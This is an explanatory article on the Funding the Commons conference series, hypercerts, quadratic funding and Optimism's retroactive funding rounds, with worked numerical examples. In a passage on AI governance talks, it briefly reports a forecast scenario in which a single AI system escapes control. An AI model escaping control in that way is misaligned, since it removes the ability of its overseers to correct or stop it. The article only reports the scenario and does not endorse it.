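# Funding the Commons, hypercerts and retroactive funding for public goods and AI safety

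## What Funding the Commons is and how AI entered its programme

Funding the Commons is a series of conferences on how to pay for public goods, such as open-source software and published safety research, which many people benefit from whether or not they paid for them. The technology company Protocol Labs started the conferences in 2021, and the series had reached its fifteenth gathering by March 2026. Many of the speakers and sponsors come from the blockchain industry, which builds shared digital ledgers and the currencies that run on them. AI was at first one of several reasons for wanting better ways to coordinate. It became a conference theme in 2024, and in 2026 the organisers proposed letting AI systems help decide where money goes.

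### Why public goods go short of money

Economists call something a public good if nobody can shut others out of using it and one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. Clean air and open-source code both fit this definition. In *Announcing LabWeek Public Goods in April 2024*, Protocol Labs gave three reasons why such goods attract less money than they are worth to society: suppliers see no profit in them, their benefits are hard to measure, and users assume that somebody else has paid (free riding).

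*Seeding Sustainable Growth for Public Goods in Tech* (Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web, 2024) illustrates this with a community garden. Suppose the garden costs $1,000 and each of 100 neighbours would get $30 of enjoyment from it. Together they would get $3,000 of enjoyment, three times the cost. But a neighbour who gives $10 pays for a hundredth of the garden, which brings that neighbour 30 cents of enjoyment and the other 99 a total of $29.70. Each neighbour does better by keeping the $10, and if they all reason this way, the garden won't be built.

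Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, raised the same difficulty at one of the conferences. According to Protocol Labs' *Transcription* of the talk, he argued that individual donors must either be very altruistic or gain more than a dollar for themselves from every dollar they give. Companies can give more because the people who decide are not spending their own money, but a good that depends on company money tends to come under company control.

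A funder also has to decide when to pay. A town council that wants to help the gardeners can give them money in March based on a plan, which is prospective funding, the method of an ordinary grant. Or it can wait until September and pay according to what has grown, which is retroactive funding. Buterin favoured retroactive funding because the funder does not have to predict results. Predicting is hard, and groups that vote on predictions tend to conform and miss important things.

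The gardeners still need seeds in March. Buterin suggested that an investor could pay for them in return for a share of the September award. The investor has to believe that the council will really pay, so the pool of money has to be large and dependable. Buterin said that giving people that confidence over decades was an open problem, and he did not claim to have a very good solution for measuring impact either.

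### From a company workshop to an independent series

The company Protocol Labs created IPFS, a system for storing and sharing files across many computers, and Filecoin, a network that pays people in tokens for storage space. A blockchain token is a tradable unit of value on a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single company controls the ledger. Much of the blockchain industry's interest in public goods comes from tokens, because a project issues its own and can set part of the supply aside for work that benefits everyone.

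Juan Benet, the founder of Protocol Labs, urged projects to do this early. In Protocol Labs' *Transcription* of a 2022 talk, Benet reasoned that blockchain communities were still young and idealistic and that competition would later make such a policy harder to pass. Blockchains were then worth between one and three trillion dollars, depending on the month, which Benet thought was large enough for serious experiments and small enough that a failed one would not be a catastrophe. Benet also warned that incentives can have unintended effects. Bitcoin's enormous energy use follows from a reward rule and a price, and Benet called it "kind of an accident" because nobody had set out to consume that much power.

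The first event took place in November 2021. The second was a virtual summit on 3 and 4 March 2022, which the company's Network Goods team ran. Protocol Labs Research's *Funding the Commons* (2022) lists four themes:

- ways to encourage open-source innovation and keep critical projects maintained
- incentives for risky research
- incentives, mechanisms and markets that could fund public goods at scale
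- ways to coordinate on ambitious research projects.

Some of the speakers had a long-standing interest in AI, although it was not among the themes. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, represented the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, two organisations concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Allison Duettmann came from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports frontier technology. The other two announced speakers were Scott Moore of Gitcoin, a platform for funding open-source work, and Tom Kalil of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Futures. Andrew Critch also spoke in the series about the S-process, a method of dividing grants that Tallinn has relied on for his own giving. In 2022 the series included the first talks on hypercerts, a standard record of who did what useful work.

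Benet spoke at the third event, the first held in person, and set targets for the following year. One was a grant programme for researchers and builders, starting with a $5 million fund. Another was a market worth around $50 million in impact certificates, which are tradable claims to the credit for useful work. Benet called the $50 million figure very ambitious but achievable.

By April 2024, Funding the Commons (2024) described itself as an independent project "incubated" by Protocol Labs, which was still a sponsor. In 2023 it held events in Paris in July and Berlin in September, followed by shorter events in Istanbul and a conference in Taipei before the end of the year. The organisers reported 400 attendees in Paris and 350 in Berlin on Optimism's *Funding the Commons* page, part of a funding round run by the blockchain network.

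The 2024 numbers are harder to compare. The page for the eighth conference, in Berkeley, lists 267 sign-ups. Funding the Commons (2024) reported 538 participants at the tenth, in Tokyo, well above the 300 to 400 it had told potential sponsors to expect (Funding the Commons, 2024). Earth Commons, the environmental branch of the series, gives a figure of 1,070 for Bangkok in November, but that includes a residency, a hackathon and a design workshop as well as the conference, so it can't be compared directly with the Tokyo figure. All these counts come from the organisers.

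### Where the money came from and where it went

The organisers of Funding the Commons describe themselves differently to different audiences. In *Filecoin RetroPGF-1*, an application for retroactive funding, they called the series "the premier conference for public goods funding" in its part of the blockchain world. The financial details in such applications are more useful than an applicant's claims about itself, and they show that the organisation raises money for events and passes on fairly little.

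For the 2023 conferences and residency, the organisers reported $202,945 from sponsors and $22,244 from ticket sales, so sponsors supplied about nine-tenths of the income. Sponsorship packages for Tokyo ran from $5,000 to $40,000. Most of the Berkeley sponsors were blockchain organisations, several of which run funding schemes that the speakers came to discuss. This gives the organisers some reason to treat the subject favourably, but Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, said in a testimonial on the series' home page, Funding the Commons' *Advancing the future of coordination and funding*, that people there talk openly about failures.

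The series has also sought funding through the methods it promotes, with modest results. Gitcoin's *Funding the Commons* page shows $1,562.59 from 148 donors, plus $1,818.11 from matching pools. In 2025 the organisers asked Project Catalyst, the Cardano blockchain's grant programme, for 60,000 Cardano tokens towards a conference in Buenos Aires. That was about $42,000 at the exchange rate in their budget, which appears in Project Catalyst's *Funding the Commons* entry.

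Funding the Commons has also given out money on a small scale. A hackathon in November 2024 drew 116 projects and offered $110,000 in prizes, according to Earth Commons. The application to Filecoin describes a Builder Basic Income Fund, which pays developers a steady sum so that they can keep working on open-source projects, but it gives no amount. It also doesn't mention anything like the $5 million fund that Benet had hoped for. Funding the Commons has brought people together, given new ideas a first hearing and run small trials, while others have made the large payments for public goods in this field.

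### AI in the programme

In the talk at the third event, in 2022, Benet had already listed "unaligned AI" (AI whose aims conflict with those of people) alongside nuclear war and engineered pandemics as extreme "public bads", the reverse of public goods. Benet also said that many people expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI with the full range of human abilities), within a decade or two, and found this extremely alarming. Benet proposed better tools for coordination, which would help with all these dangers, and the targets that followed concerned markets, evaluation and governance.

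AI became one of the conference's two subjects, alongside the open web, at Berkeley in April 2024. The organisers wanted to explore how AI could help fund and build public goods, and how far AI is itself a public good. Three months later, "AI Alignment", the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, was one of six items on the Tokyo agenda, along with population decline and regional development. AI had only two brief mentions in the Bangkok programme (Funding the Commons, 2024): AI ethics, under the heading of infrastructure, and AI as one of several tools for protecting and restoring the environment.

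The twelfth edition, held on 15 and 16 March 2025 at the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library in San Francisco, went much further and gave AI governance and decentralised infrastructure a track of their own (Funding the Commons, 2025). One question in the track was "How do we fund and structure AI alignment without reinforcing corporate monopolies?" The worry is presumably that money for safety research can strengthen the few companies that build the most capable AI systems, because they also employ many of the people who know how to make those systems safe. Another session was to consider whether anyone could still fund AI for the public benefit, or whether corporate capture had already made that impossible.

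The talks mostly addressed the second half of that concern, the concentration of power. In Funding the Commons' *Decentralized Scenarios Under Short AGI Timelines* (2025), Duettmann started from forecasts that put AGI two to five years away. Most of these forecasts assume that only a few actors will control AI. In the favourable version, the leading laboratories work closely with a government or are nationalised, and in the bad one a single AI system escapes control. Duettmann asked whether any decentralised outcome could work on so short a schedule. A panel, Funding the Commons' *Decentralized AI* (2025), then discussed what a good future with many competing AI systems might look like and how the balance between attack and defence would affect it.

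In *Collective Intelligence vs Superintelligence*, the social scientist Seth Frey (2025) argued on economic grounds that firms running on AI may have increasing returns to scale, with each becoming more efficient as it grows. The largest firm would then always have the advantage, and one company could end up dominating the global economy.

The programme also included a session on AI tools for navigating existential risk, with Ben Goldhaber of the Future of Life Foundation among the speakers (Funding the Commons, 2025). Evan Miyazono, who had earlier built the research grants team at Protocol Labs, spoke on AI governance and public policy. These sessions brought AI safety people into a conference on funding. But the abstracts for Duettmann, Frey and the panel proposed no way of paying for safety research, so the organisers' question about alignment funding got less of an answer than their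 question about monopoly.

AI then became less prominent again. A forum in Berlin in June 2025 had the theme "Infrastructures of Resilience", and the fourteenth edition, in Buenos Aires that November, dealt with financial tools for everyday needs such as payments and savings, which Funding the Commons (2025) called "RealFi".

### The floor budgets of March 2026

The fifteenth gathering, held on 14 and 15 March 2026, centred on AI. It took place in Frontier Tower, a 16-floor former office building in San Francisco where each floor has its own theme and is supposed to govern itself. According to Frontier Tower's announcement, *Funding the Commons SF*, the organisers wanted to try out the funding and governance systems that humanity would need "before superintelligence arrives". Nine floors were to host events, including floors for robotics, biotechnology and art, and one where visitors could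 take part in live funding rounds.

The building itself was to be an experiment in which every floor would receive a budget, decide on its own how to spend it, and present its method during the event. In a later version of the announcement, Frontier Tower gave the floor leads full control over programme and spending, provided that they documented and published how they made decisions. A fifth of the profits would go to a new community treasury controlled jointly by humans and AI.

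Frontier Tower published no figure for the budgets in either version of the plan and did not explain what powers the AI would have over the treasury. The fifth was a share of profits, so an event that only covered its costs would contribute nothing. The organisers promised "a live dataset on human coordination", but the floors differed in members and activities as well as rules, and the announcement included no common measure of success. Complete records would therefore have shown how each floor made its choices, but would have been much weaker evidence of which method was best.

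There seems to be no public account of how the floors spent their budgets or how much reached the treasury. The series does not appear to have held another gathering in 2026.

Frontier Tower's fourteenth floor planned a longer trial, the *Human Flourishing Floor Governance Experiment*, which invited members to spend several months proposing projects and dividing a shared budget, with grants from Protocol Labs and the funding platform Octant. They were to use Simocracy, a system in which AI stand-ins deliberate on their owners' behalf. Twenty-two people signed up for the introductory session, according to its page.

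The trial probably ended early. Waxmann (2026), in *Inside the S.F. tower where biotech hackers and AI founders are trying*, reported for the *San Francisco Chronicle* that by June the leaders of three floors had left: robotics, the maker space and Human Flourishing. All three had been on the March programme. The tower's management had closed the Human Flourishing floor and planned to merge it with another. Christian Nagel, a co-founder of the tower, cited disagreements over intellectual property and "mutual respect". Mingzhu Heseri, who had founded the floor, said that the owners had promised joint ownership and then driven out the communities that built the place. Waxmann did not discuss the March budgets, but found that a central team of the founders and a committee had the final say over space, funding and membership, so the floors had less power over money than the announcement had suggested.

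## Impact certificates and hypercerts: how credit for useful work is recorded, divided and sold

The investor who buys the gardeners' seeds needs something to hold until the council pays in September. In 2014 the computer scientist Paul Christiano described a tradable impact certificate that could serve this purpose. Hypercerts, which David Dalrymple presented at Funding the Commons in 2022, turned the idea into a standard record. Since 2025 the Hypercerts Foundation, which maintains the format, has rebuilt it without the tradable part. The format's largest reported use is now as a register for donations.

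### Christiano's proposal

Anyone who does something good can issue a certificate for it, even just by announcing it, and can then keep, sell or divide the certificate. The scheme depends on donors who agree to treat owning a certificate as equal to having done the work. Such a donor doesn't mind whether they spend $100 doing a good deed or buying the certificate for an equally good one.

In Christiano's example, investors pay to develop a malaria vaccine and receive certificates in return. If the vaccine works, they sell the certificates to a philanthropist who cares about malaria. The philanthropist pays what, in hindsight, it would have been worth to get the vaccine developed.

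A buyer should honour a certificate only if the people who did the work issued it and no other certificate exists for that work. The scheme enforces neither condition, so the buyer has to trust the issuer, much as an ordinary grantmaker has to trust a grantee.

Christiano also theorized that if everyone who wants more cosmology research uses certificates, the price of a study's certificate should approach the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more study of the same value. Suppose that cost is $10,000. If certificates sell for $12,000, researchers can earn $2,000 by doing another study, and they will keep doing so until the price falls. If certificates sell for $8,000, donors who have been paying for new studies will buy certificates instead, which pushes the price up.

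Christiano saw that donors could overpay for certificates. Say three groups can produce equally good studies for $2,000, $5,000 and $10,000, and donors want all three. Each certificate sells for about $10,000, so the donors pay $30,000 for work that cost $17,000. If the cheapest group would have done its study anyway, the $10,000 it receives changes nothing. His hypothetical example was particle physicists who would have to go out of their way to avoid doing some cosmology. He guessed that many cheap opportunities to do good go unused, and that getting people to take them matters more than the overpayment. If he was wrong, he expected the first donors to adopt certificates to suffer most.

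### The Impact Purchase

Christiano and another researcher, Katja Grace, tried the idea in 2015, setting aside $10,000 to buy certificates for finished projects in ten rounds of $1,000. Each applicant named an asking price, defined as the smallest sum for which they would be willing to undo the good their project had done. Christiano and Grace chose this definition because people often do altruistic work for less than their time is worth when they want the result, and they wanted applicants to state the full price. They weighed the asking prices against their own estimates of impact in an auction designed so that nobody gained by misstating a price. They planned to buy a little less than half of each project's impact and leave the rest with the applicant.

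The first round drew eight submissions, including research, party planning, teaching and a gift to the charity GiveDirectly. According to The Impact Purchase, Christiano and Grace evaluated five and bought shares in two. One was Ben Kuhn's review of the research on donation matching. Kuhn reported selling 50% of its impact and told readers to consider it "only 50% as much of a good deed" as before. The purchase implied a price of about $1,200 for the whole review, so half would have cost about $600.

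Christiano and Grace found it hard to evaluate projects with reasonable accuracy and still be quick enough for the evaluation to be worth the effort. They had $1,000 to spend, so five evaluations that each took $200 worth of somebody's time would have cost as much as the awards. Dividing shared credit was also harder than they had expected. They declined to evaluate a submission about getting papers translated because they could not separate that contribution from the translation itself. They were willing to buy a donation to GiveDirectly from the donor, but not the results of the cash transfer it paid for, because other donors and the charity had also contributed to those results.

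In *Rounds 1*, Christiano and Grace (2015) described five completed rounds of a planned ten. The purchases included credit for research blog posts, translation and outreach. The experiment showed that people will sell credit for their work and that two careful buyers can put a price on it. With no investors or resale, it was closer to a series of small prizes than to a market.

### What an investor would pay

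Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Restrictions*, argued that paying afterwards rewards good work rather than successful fundraising, because predictions of impact are not very accurate. They recognised that someone still has to supply money at the start. Small donors or the people doing the work can sometimes provide it, but anything expensive needs an investor.

If a project has a 10% chance of success and a funder will pay $1 million for its certificate on success, a risk-neutral investor (one who cares only about the average return) will pay up to 10% of $1 million, or $100,000, for the certificate now. If the work costs $60,000, that sale can fund it.

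The sum falls quickly when the investor doubts the funder. If there is an even chance that the funder will still buy the certificate if the project succeeds, the certificate is worth $50,000. If the payment is also five years away and the investor could earn 5% a year elsewhere, it is worth about $39,000, and the $60,000 project does not start. Most real investors also dislike risk and would pay even less.

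The funder doesn't save money on average. Ten such projects would bring one success and one payment of $1 million, the same as ten grants of $100,000. The gain has to come from investors who choose projects better than the funder would, or from people who work harder because they own part of the result. In its whitepaper, the Hypercerts Foundation (2023) therefore recommended retroactive funding only where time will reveal something about a project's value. If everyone already knows what the work will achieve, a grant is simpler.

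### What a hypercert records

Dalrymple gave two talks on hypercerts at Funding the Commons, on 4 March and 24 June 2022, according to the Hypercerts Foundation's *Papers, Articles, Presentations*. Hypercerts were meant to provide a common record that would work with any method of payment, including grants, prizes and sales to investors. In the whitepaper, each hypercert has six fields. The example here adapts the foundation's own example of somebody who protects trees.

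| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Set of contributors | Who did the work | Contributor 1 |
| Scope of work | What they did | Protecting trees in area X |
| Time of work | When they did it | 2013 |
| Scope of impact | Which effects the hypercert covers | Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere |
| Time of impact | When those effects occur | From 2013, with no end date |
| Rights of the owners | What an owner may do or receive | Public display of support |

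The trees also shelter wildlife, so the contributor can issue a second hypercert for every effect except the one on carbon dioxide, and sell it to a funder who cares about biodiversity. But the whitepaper does not allow a hypercert to exclude negative effects.

Owners can also repackage hypercerts. The whitepaper's example is IPFS, the file-sharing system from Protocol Labs. Suppose its developers had issued one hypercert for each of the five quarters that led to version 0.1. Few people would want to own a single quarter of unfinished work, so the owners could merge the five into one hypercert for IPFS 0.1. They could then split it into two hypercerts, one for the invention of IPFS and one for the first working program, for buyers who value one more than the other. An owner who doesn't intend to sell a hypercert can retire it by sending it to an address from which nobody can move it, which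 proves that they were the final buyer.

Several people can own shares in one hypercert, as they can in a company. In the whitepaper's example, Alice creates a hypercert and transfers 20% of it to Bob. Suppose Bob paid $5,000 for this share before the work began. If a retroactive funder later buys the whole hypercert for $100,000, Alice receives $80,000 and Bob receives $20,000. If no funder appears, Bob loses his $5,000.

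The funder might want only the work done after 2000 and offer $60,000 for it. Alice can split her holding by date into 80% of the earlier work and 80% of the later work, then sell the later part for $48,000. Her split doesn't change Bob's 20%, so he must make the same split before he can sell his share of the later work for the remaining $12,000. All of these sales require a transferable hypercert, and a hypercert's creator can forbid resale.

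### The rules of the ledger

Dalrymple, writing as davidad (2022), in *Hypercerts*, set out what the ledger must guarantee. The main rules are:

- Contributors must approve minting, which is the creation of a hypercert for their work.
- Owners must approve any transfer that reduces their share.
- Claims are never forgotten. Owners can sell, merge or split a claim, but the work stays claimed.
- The shares at any point never add up to more than 100%.

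A "point" is one exact combination of contributor, work, time and the other fields. Each hypercert covers a block of points. Minting gives the contributor 100% of a new block. The ledger allows this only if the block doesn't overlap an existing one, so nobody can sell 60% of the same work to each of two buyers.

These rules protect buyers only when software can recognise that two descriptions refer to the same work. The whitepaper keeps the ban on overlaps as a principle, but it lets people create hypercerts with any content on any blockchain that supports them. In its example, one hypercert on Ethereum covers "IPFS" and another on Filecoin covers the web address of the IPFS code, with the same contributor and dates. The foundation planned search tools to find such pairs and relied on evaluators to say which hypercert deserved support. Buyers therefore still depend on Christiano's second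 condition, that the certificate be the only one for the work, and have better tools for checking it but no guarantee that it holds.

Contributors' approval is also less certain than the draft suggests, because the whitepaper allows them to be identified by ordinary names or pseudonyms as well as blockchain addresses, and a typed name can't be used to sign anything.

Under the June draft, two people who wrote a paper together could each mint a hypercert for it without an overlap, because the contributor partly defines a point. The ledger would record their claims separately but would not establish how much of the result each of them had caused, a question Christiano and Grace could not answer for the translated papers.

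### Who decides how much good it did

A hypercert can record that somebody protected 200 trees in 2022, but not how much carbon dioxide the trees removed. Anyone can publish an evaluation of that impact. The project might claim five tons, while an independent auditor might find that some trees were unhealthy and estimate four. Evaluations attach to the work and its effects rather than to a particular hypercert, so they still apply when owners merge or split their hypercerts.

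Protocol Labs argued in an August 2022 post that retroactive funding would make evaluation more honest. After an ordinary grant, neither the recipient nor the funder wants to hear that the money achieved nothing. A retroactive funder has not yet spent the money and wants to know where it will do good, so an evaluator who praises everything is no use. Protocol Labs expected evaluators to build reputations, as financial rating agencies do.

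This is a good argument about what funders want, but it assumes that they will pay for evaluations. If sellers pay, evaluators have a reason to please them. Rating agencies were paid by the sellers of mortgage securities, and gave their best grades to many that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Sellers can also evaluate themselves. With retroactive funding, a project doesn't need a persuasive plan, but it must still persuade somebody that its results were valuable, so people who are good at promoting themselves will still have an advantage. A shared record makes exaggeration easier to find if someone has time to check it.

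### Why anyone would buy past impact

The trees are already standing when a retroactive funder pays for them, so the payment does nothing more for them. Protocol Labs began its post in favour of retroactive funding with a real example. In 2022 the Berlin organisation ProjectTogether moved staff and money from other projects to help refugees from Ukraine, and funders paid for the work afterwards. Protocol Labs acknowledged that this was an emergency and that the money balanced an existing budget rather than financing the whole project. The post then gave three reasons why funders might regularly fund work this way.

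Prestige is the weakest of the reasons to buy a certificate. Protocol Labs compared hypercerts with art and imagined owning part of the claim to the Bitcoin white paper or to a cancer treatment. Some people would probably pay for that, but famous work is seldom the work that most needs money, and Christiano had doubted that owning a certificate would bring as much prestige as doing the work. For less glamorous projects, Protocol Labs suggested that a funder could take pride in a total, such as 10,000 trees or 10,000 hours of mentoring, but that would encourage projects to produce whatever is easiest to count.

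A prior commitment gives a funder a much stronger reason to pay after the work is done. A funder could promise to spend $5 million on biodiversity hypercerts every six months for ten years, $100 million in all, and make the promise binding through a contract or a program that releases the money automatically. Smaller promises have already attracted investors. The blog Astral Codex Ten and the prediction-market company Manifold Markets promised at least $20,000 in retroactive grants for forecasting projects, and investors funded 18 of them, according to the blog's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results*. This still leaves open why a funder should make such a commitment rather than give grants in advance.

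Protocol Labs answered that a funder who buys past work today and announces more purchases gives people reason to believe that future work will be bought too. This encourages them to start new work now, which is the funder's real impact. The reasoning is sound for a large funder who intends to stay in one field for many years, but weak for a small or occasional one, whose purchases hardly change anyone's expectations and who can leave the buying to others. Retroactive funding therefore has its own free-rider problem, and probably needs at least one large donor willing to go first.

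### From tokens to shared records

The first hypercerts were blockchain tokens, and the sums involved were small. The Hypercerts Foundation's *Announcements* (2025) lists among its projects a retroactive fund that collected 17 ether, Ethereum's currency, for contributors to a 2023 event, and a 2024 round that gave $60,000 to 35 projects building on hypercerts. In February 2025 the environmental group GainForest and its partners opened a marketplace for hypercerts from conservation and restoration projects. A later funding round had $20,000 in matching money and accepted 29 projects, according to the *Ecocerts Development Update*.

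During 2025 the foundation moved hypercerts to the AT Protocol, the open system behind the social network Bluesky. It wanted people to be able to publish actions, evidence and evaluations and build on them over time without depending on any single application, according to the Hypercerts Foundation's *December 2025* (2025) post. Its director, Holke Brammer, argued similarly in the abstract of a July 2026 talk, DWeb Camp's *Funding Infrastructure on the Open Web* (2026), that grant programmes keep their data in separate formats and that a common record would let every funder, and eventually AI agents, read the same information.

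The new hypercert is a different kind of object, which the Hypercerts Foundation's *What are Hypercerts?* page describes as "not a token". In the foundation's *Core Data Model*, the central record covers who did the work, what they did, when and where. Location is new, and the scope and time of impact are no longer among the central fields. Measurements and evaluations are separate records that link to the central one.

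Evaluators keep their evaluations in their own accounts, so the project cannot alter them. Each evaluation links to the record it assesses, and the Hypercerts Foundation's *Data Flow & Lifecycle* page explains that the link contains a code calculated from the record's content. If someone later changes the record, the code no longer matches, and readers can tell that the evaluation was of an earlier version.

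People can now sign up with an email address and no longer need a blockchain wallet. They can also delete their own records, although copies may survive elsewhere, according to the Hypercerts Foundation's *FAQ*. Allowing deletion abandons Dalrymple's rule that claims are never forgotten.

The larger change is that the system has replaced ownership shares with funding receipts, which record who paid for which work, how much and when. The Hypercerts Foundation's *Funding & Value Flow* page gives an example in which Alice plants 500 trees and Carol, a climate funder, supports the work. Two years later another funder, Grace, sees a good evaluation of the trees and pays as well. Both payments appear on the record, but Carol's receipt gives her no part of Grace's money. An investment like the one Bob made in Alice's earlier hypercert would now require a private contract between them.

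The foundation plans optional tokens that could restore tradable shares, but as of May 2026 it had not built them. It intends to allow only one token per record, which would stop an owner from selling the same record twice but not from writing a second record about the same work. Recent development has focused on other features. Version 1.6, released on 27 October 2026, lets receipts distinguish what a donor paid from what the project received after fees (Hypercerts Foundation, *Protocol release notes*).

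Several organisations use the new records. The Hypercerts Foundation reported in a summary of a 2026 talk that Protocol Labs saves applications for its research grants as hypercerts. At Funding the Commons in San Francisco, AI stand-ins for the participants divided $5,000 among proposals that were all hypercerts. The foundation said the results were comparable to what the participants themselves would have decided, but gave no figures.

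By far the largest reported use is Ma Earth, a funding platform for projects that restore land. Its July 2026 round supported about 200 projects in 56 countries. Over 11,700 donors gave just under $1 million, and matching funds added $1.2 million, according to the Hypercerts Foundation's *Share data with each other, keep control of your own* (2026). That averages roughly $85 per donor and $11,000 per project. The accounts, project profiles and endorsements all ran on the foundation's system, which shows that it can support a sizeable funding round. The foundation reported no sales of certificates to investors.

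## Quadratic funding and retroactive rounds: how a group decides who gets paid

A hypercert can record that Alice planted 500 trees, but it doesn't determine how much a funder should pay her. If the money comes from a shared pool, somebody has to choose between her trees and everyone else's work. Quadratic funding bases that choice on how many people donate to a project as well as how much they give. The blockchain network Optimism has instead asked selected voters to divide large sums among finished projects. Both methods can be manipulated, and judging hundreds of projects wears voters out. Since 2025, several teams have tried giving part of the job to AI.

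### The quadratic rule

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed quadratic funding for sponsors who have money but don't know which public goods people need. People donate to the projects they value, and the sponsor adds a match. To find a project's total, take the square root of each donation, add the roots together and square the result:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

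Here F is what the project receives and each c is one person's donation. The match is F minus the donations. Suppose three projects each raise $100, and the sponsor has $900 for matching.

| Project | Donations | Sum of square roots | Total under the formula | Full match | Match from the $900 pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 of $4 | 50 | $2,500 | $2,400 | $800 |
| B | 1 of $100 | 10 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
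| C | 4 of $25 | 20 | $400 | $300 | $100 |

The full matches add up to $2,700, three times what the sponsor has, so each project gets a third of its full match.

### Why the rule is efficient in theory

The square roots give each of the 100 neighbours a reason to contribute to the community garden. Each gets 3 cents of enjoyment from every dollar spent on it. If they each give 10 cents, the formula produces exactly the $1,000 needed, with the sponsor paying $990. A neighbour who keeps the 10 cents shrinks the garden's budget by about $20 and so loses about 60 cents of enjoyment.

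Funding for a project is efficient when one more dollar would produce exactly one dollar of total benefit. Let S be the sum of the square roots of all donations, and let v be one donor's own benefit from another dollar of funding. Under the formula, when someone who has given c donates a little more, the project's funding rises by S/√c times the extra donation. The donor keeps giving until v × S/√c = 1, so v = √c/S. Adding up v over all donors gives S/S, or 1, which is the condition for efficient funding.

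With ordinary donations, each donor stops giving when another dollar of funding would be worth only a dollar to them. If 100 people benefit equally, that next dollar would be worth $100 to the group, but nobody gives it. Matching donations at a fixed rate, as New York City does with its six-to-one match for small political donations, reduces the shortfall but doesn't adjust for the number of people who benefit. Majority voting can reject something that a minority values highly.

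Buterin and colleagues needed several assumptions for this result:

- The sponsor can identify each person, so nobody donates under two names.
- People act in their own interest and do not collude.
- What a project is worth to someone doesn't depend on which other projects get money.
- People value benefits in dollars, and a dollar counts the same whoever holds it (economists call this quasi-linear utility). The rule therefore takes the distribution of wealth as already fair.
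- Each further dollar brings a project's users a little less benefit than the one before.
- Taxes cover the full match without changing how people behave.

They also assumed that people know one another's preferences, but said that the result does not depend heavily on this.

A fixed matching pool violates the assumption about taxes. Project A received a third of its full match, so its donors had less reason to give than the theory requires, and part of any extra match they won would have come from B and C. Projects in a real quadratic round therefore compete for a limited sum, and the proof of efficiency doesn't apply. The round still rewards broad support, which may be what a sponsor wants.

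### Fake donors and Gitcoin's defences

Now suppose B's only donor opens 25 accounts and gives $4 from each. B's full match rises from nothing to $2,400, the same as A's. The three full matches add up to $5,100, and the $900 pool covers less than a fifth of that. A and B get about $424 each and C gets about $53, so A loses almost half its match even though B's donor has spent no extra money.

This is called a Sybil attack, and is a serious problem on blockchains because new accounts cost almost nothing. David Dao, who works on AI and funding at the environmental group GainForest, wrote in *The Legitimacy Engine* that attackers had created thousands of fake wallets to drain matching pools. Groups of projects had also agreed to support one another. Identity checks do not prevent this kind of collusion, nor do they stop a donor from giving 25 real friends $4 each to donate.

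Gitcoin has been the main user of quadratic funding. Its best-known defence against fake accounts is Passport, a tool that scores the evidence that an account belongs to one real person, such as long-standing accounts on other services. In the example, 24 extra accounts won project B $424, or about $18 each, so a check would deter B's donor only if a convincing fake identity cost more than that. Gitcoin has also used versions of the formula that give a smaller match when the same donors keep backing the same projects. This makes collusion less profitable, but it can penalise a close community whose members like the same projects and aren't colluding.

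The rewards for cheating can be large. In one environmental round that Gitcoin hosted in 2025, 579 donors gave $10,817 and the organisers distributed $90,000 in matching funds, according to the *AI ImpactQF + Regen Coordination Global GG23 Retrospective*. On average, each donated dollar brought in more than $8 of matching.

That round was part of GG23, Gitcoin's twenty-third season of grants. In *GG23 Pre-Ratification Proposal*, the programme's head, writing as Mathildadv.eth, proposed a budget of $1.348 million, including $1.2 million for matching. In mid-2025 Gitcoin dissolved Grants Lab, its software business, and *Composting Gitcoin 2.0* acknowledged that the organisation had never become profitable. Donors were also losing interest, according to an analysis of 5.2 million donation records that Gitcoin summarised in *Gitcoin Grants 24*.

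Gitcoin's members approved the $1,053,469 requested for 2026 operations in the *Gitcoin DAO 2026 Budget Request*. Outside funders had supplied 54% of the money for the twenty-fourth season. *Gitcoin 2026 Strategy* set a target of 60% to 70% and scheduled the next season for the second quarter of 2026. Another plan, *2026 strategy*, described that season as a mixture of grants, interest-earning deposits and investments in a single field, which would make quadratic funding at most one method among several. It is unclear whether the season took place. In August 2026, members were still discussing a new governance system on Gitcoin's forum.

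### Optimism's retroactive rounds

Optimism runs a network that processes Ethereum transactions more cheaply. In 2021 it worked with Buterin on a proposal for retroactive funding by a "results oracle", a body that would decide which finished projects had proved useful.

In practice, the oracle became a vote among "badgeholders", people the Optimism community selects for their reputation and expertise. Each has the same voting power, however many tokens they own, and must follow a code of conduct that covers conflicts of interest. Selecting the voters removes most of the danger from fake accounts, because creating a new wallet doesn't give anyone a vote.

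Optimism's sums are far larger than Gitcoin's. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for the first four rounds at over $100 million, with another $1.3 billion set aside. Optimism pays in its own token, OP, so these dollar values change with the token's price. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* gives the total for four rounds as more than 71 million OP.

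Optimism kept changing how it turned votes into payments. Suppose three badgeholders each have 100 votes to divide between projects X and Y. Ana gives all of hers to X, while Ben and Chloe each give 36 to X and 64 to Y.

| Round | How the votes become payments | X's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add the square roots of the votes for each project | 58% |
| 2 | Add the votes, which is equivalent to taking the mean | 57% |
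| 3 | Take the median (middle) vote among those who voted for the project, with a minimum number of voters and a minimum amount | 36% |
| 4 | Take the median, cap large payments, and drop projects that fall below a minimum | 36% |

The last two figures assume no cap or minimum applies. X wins under the first two rules because Ana's strong support counts. It loses under the median, which would be the same if Ana had given X only 40 votes. The median therefore protects a round from one extreme ballot, but it does not reflect how strongly a minority feels. Round 1 used quadratic voting, which resembles quadratic funding but does not square the sum. Voters also divided Optimism's money rather than giving their own.

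### What two studies found about the voting

Briman and colleagues tested the four rules against seven standards from voting theory. None of the rules was strategyproof, because under each one a voter acting alone can sometimes gain by misstating a preference. For example, suppose there are two voters under the Round 2 rule, and one wants X to get 75% of the money while the other wants it to get nothing. If both vote honestly, X gets 37.5%. If the first voter instead gives everything to X, it gets 50%, closer to what that voter wanted.

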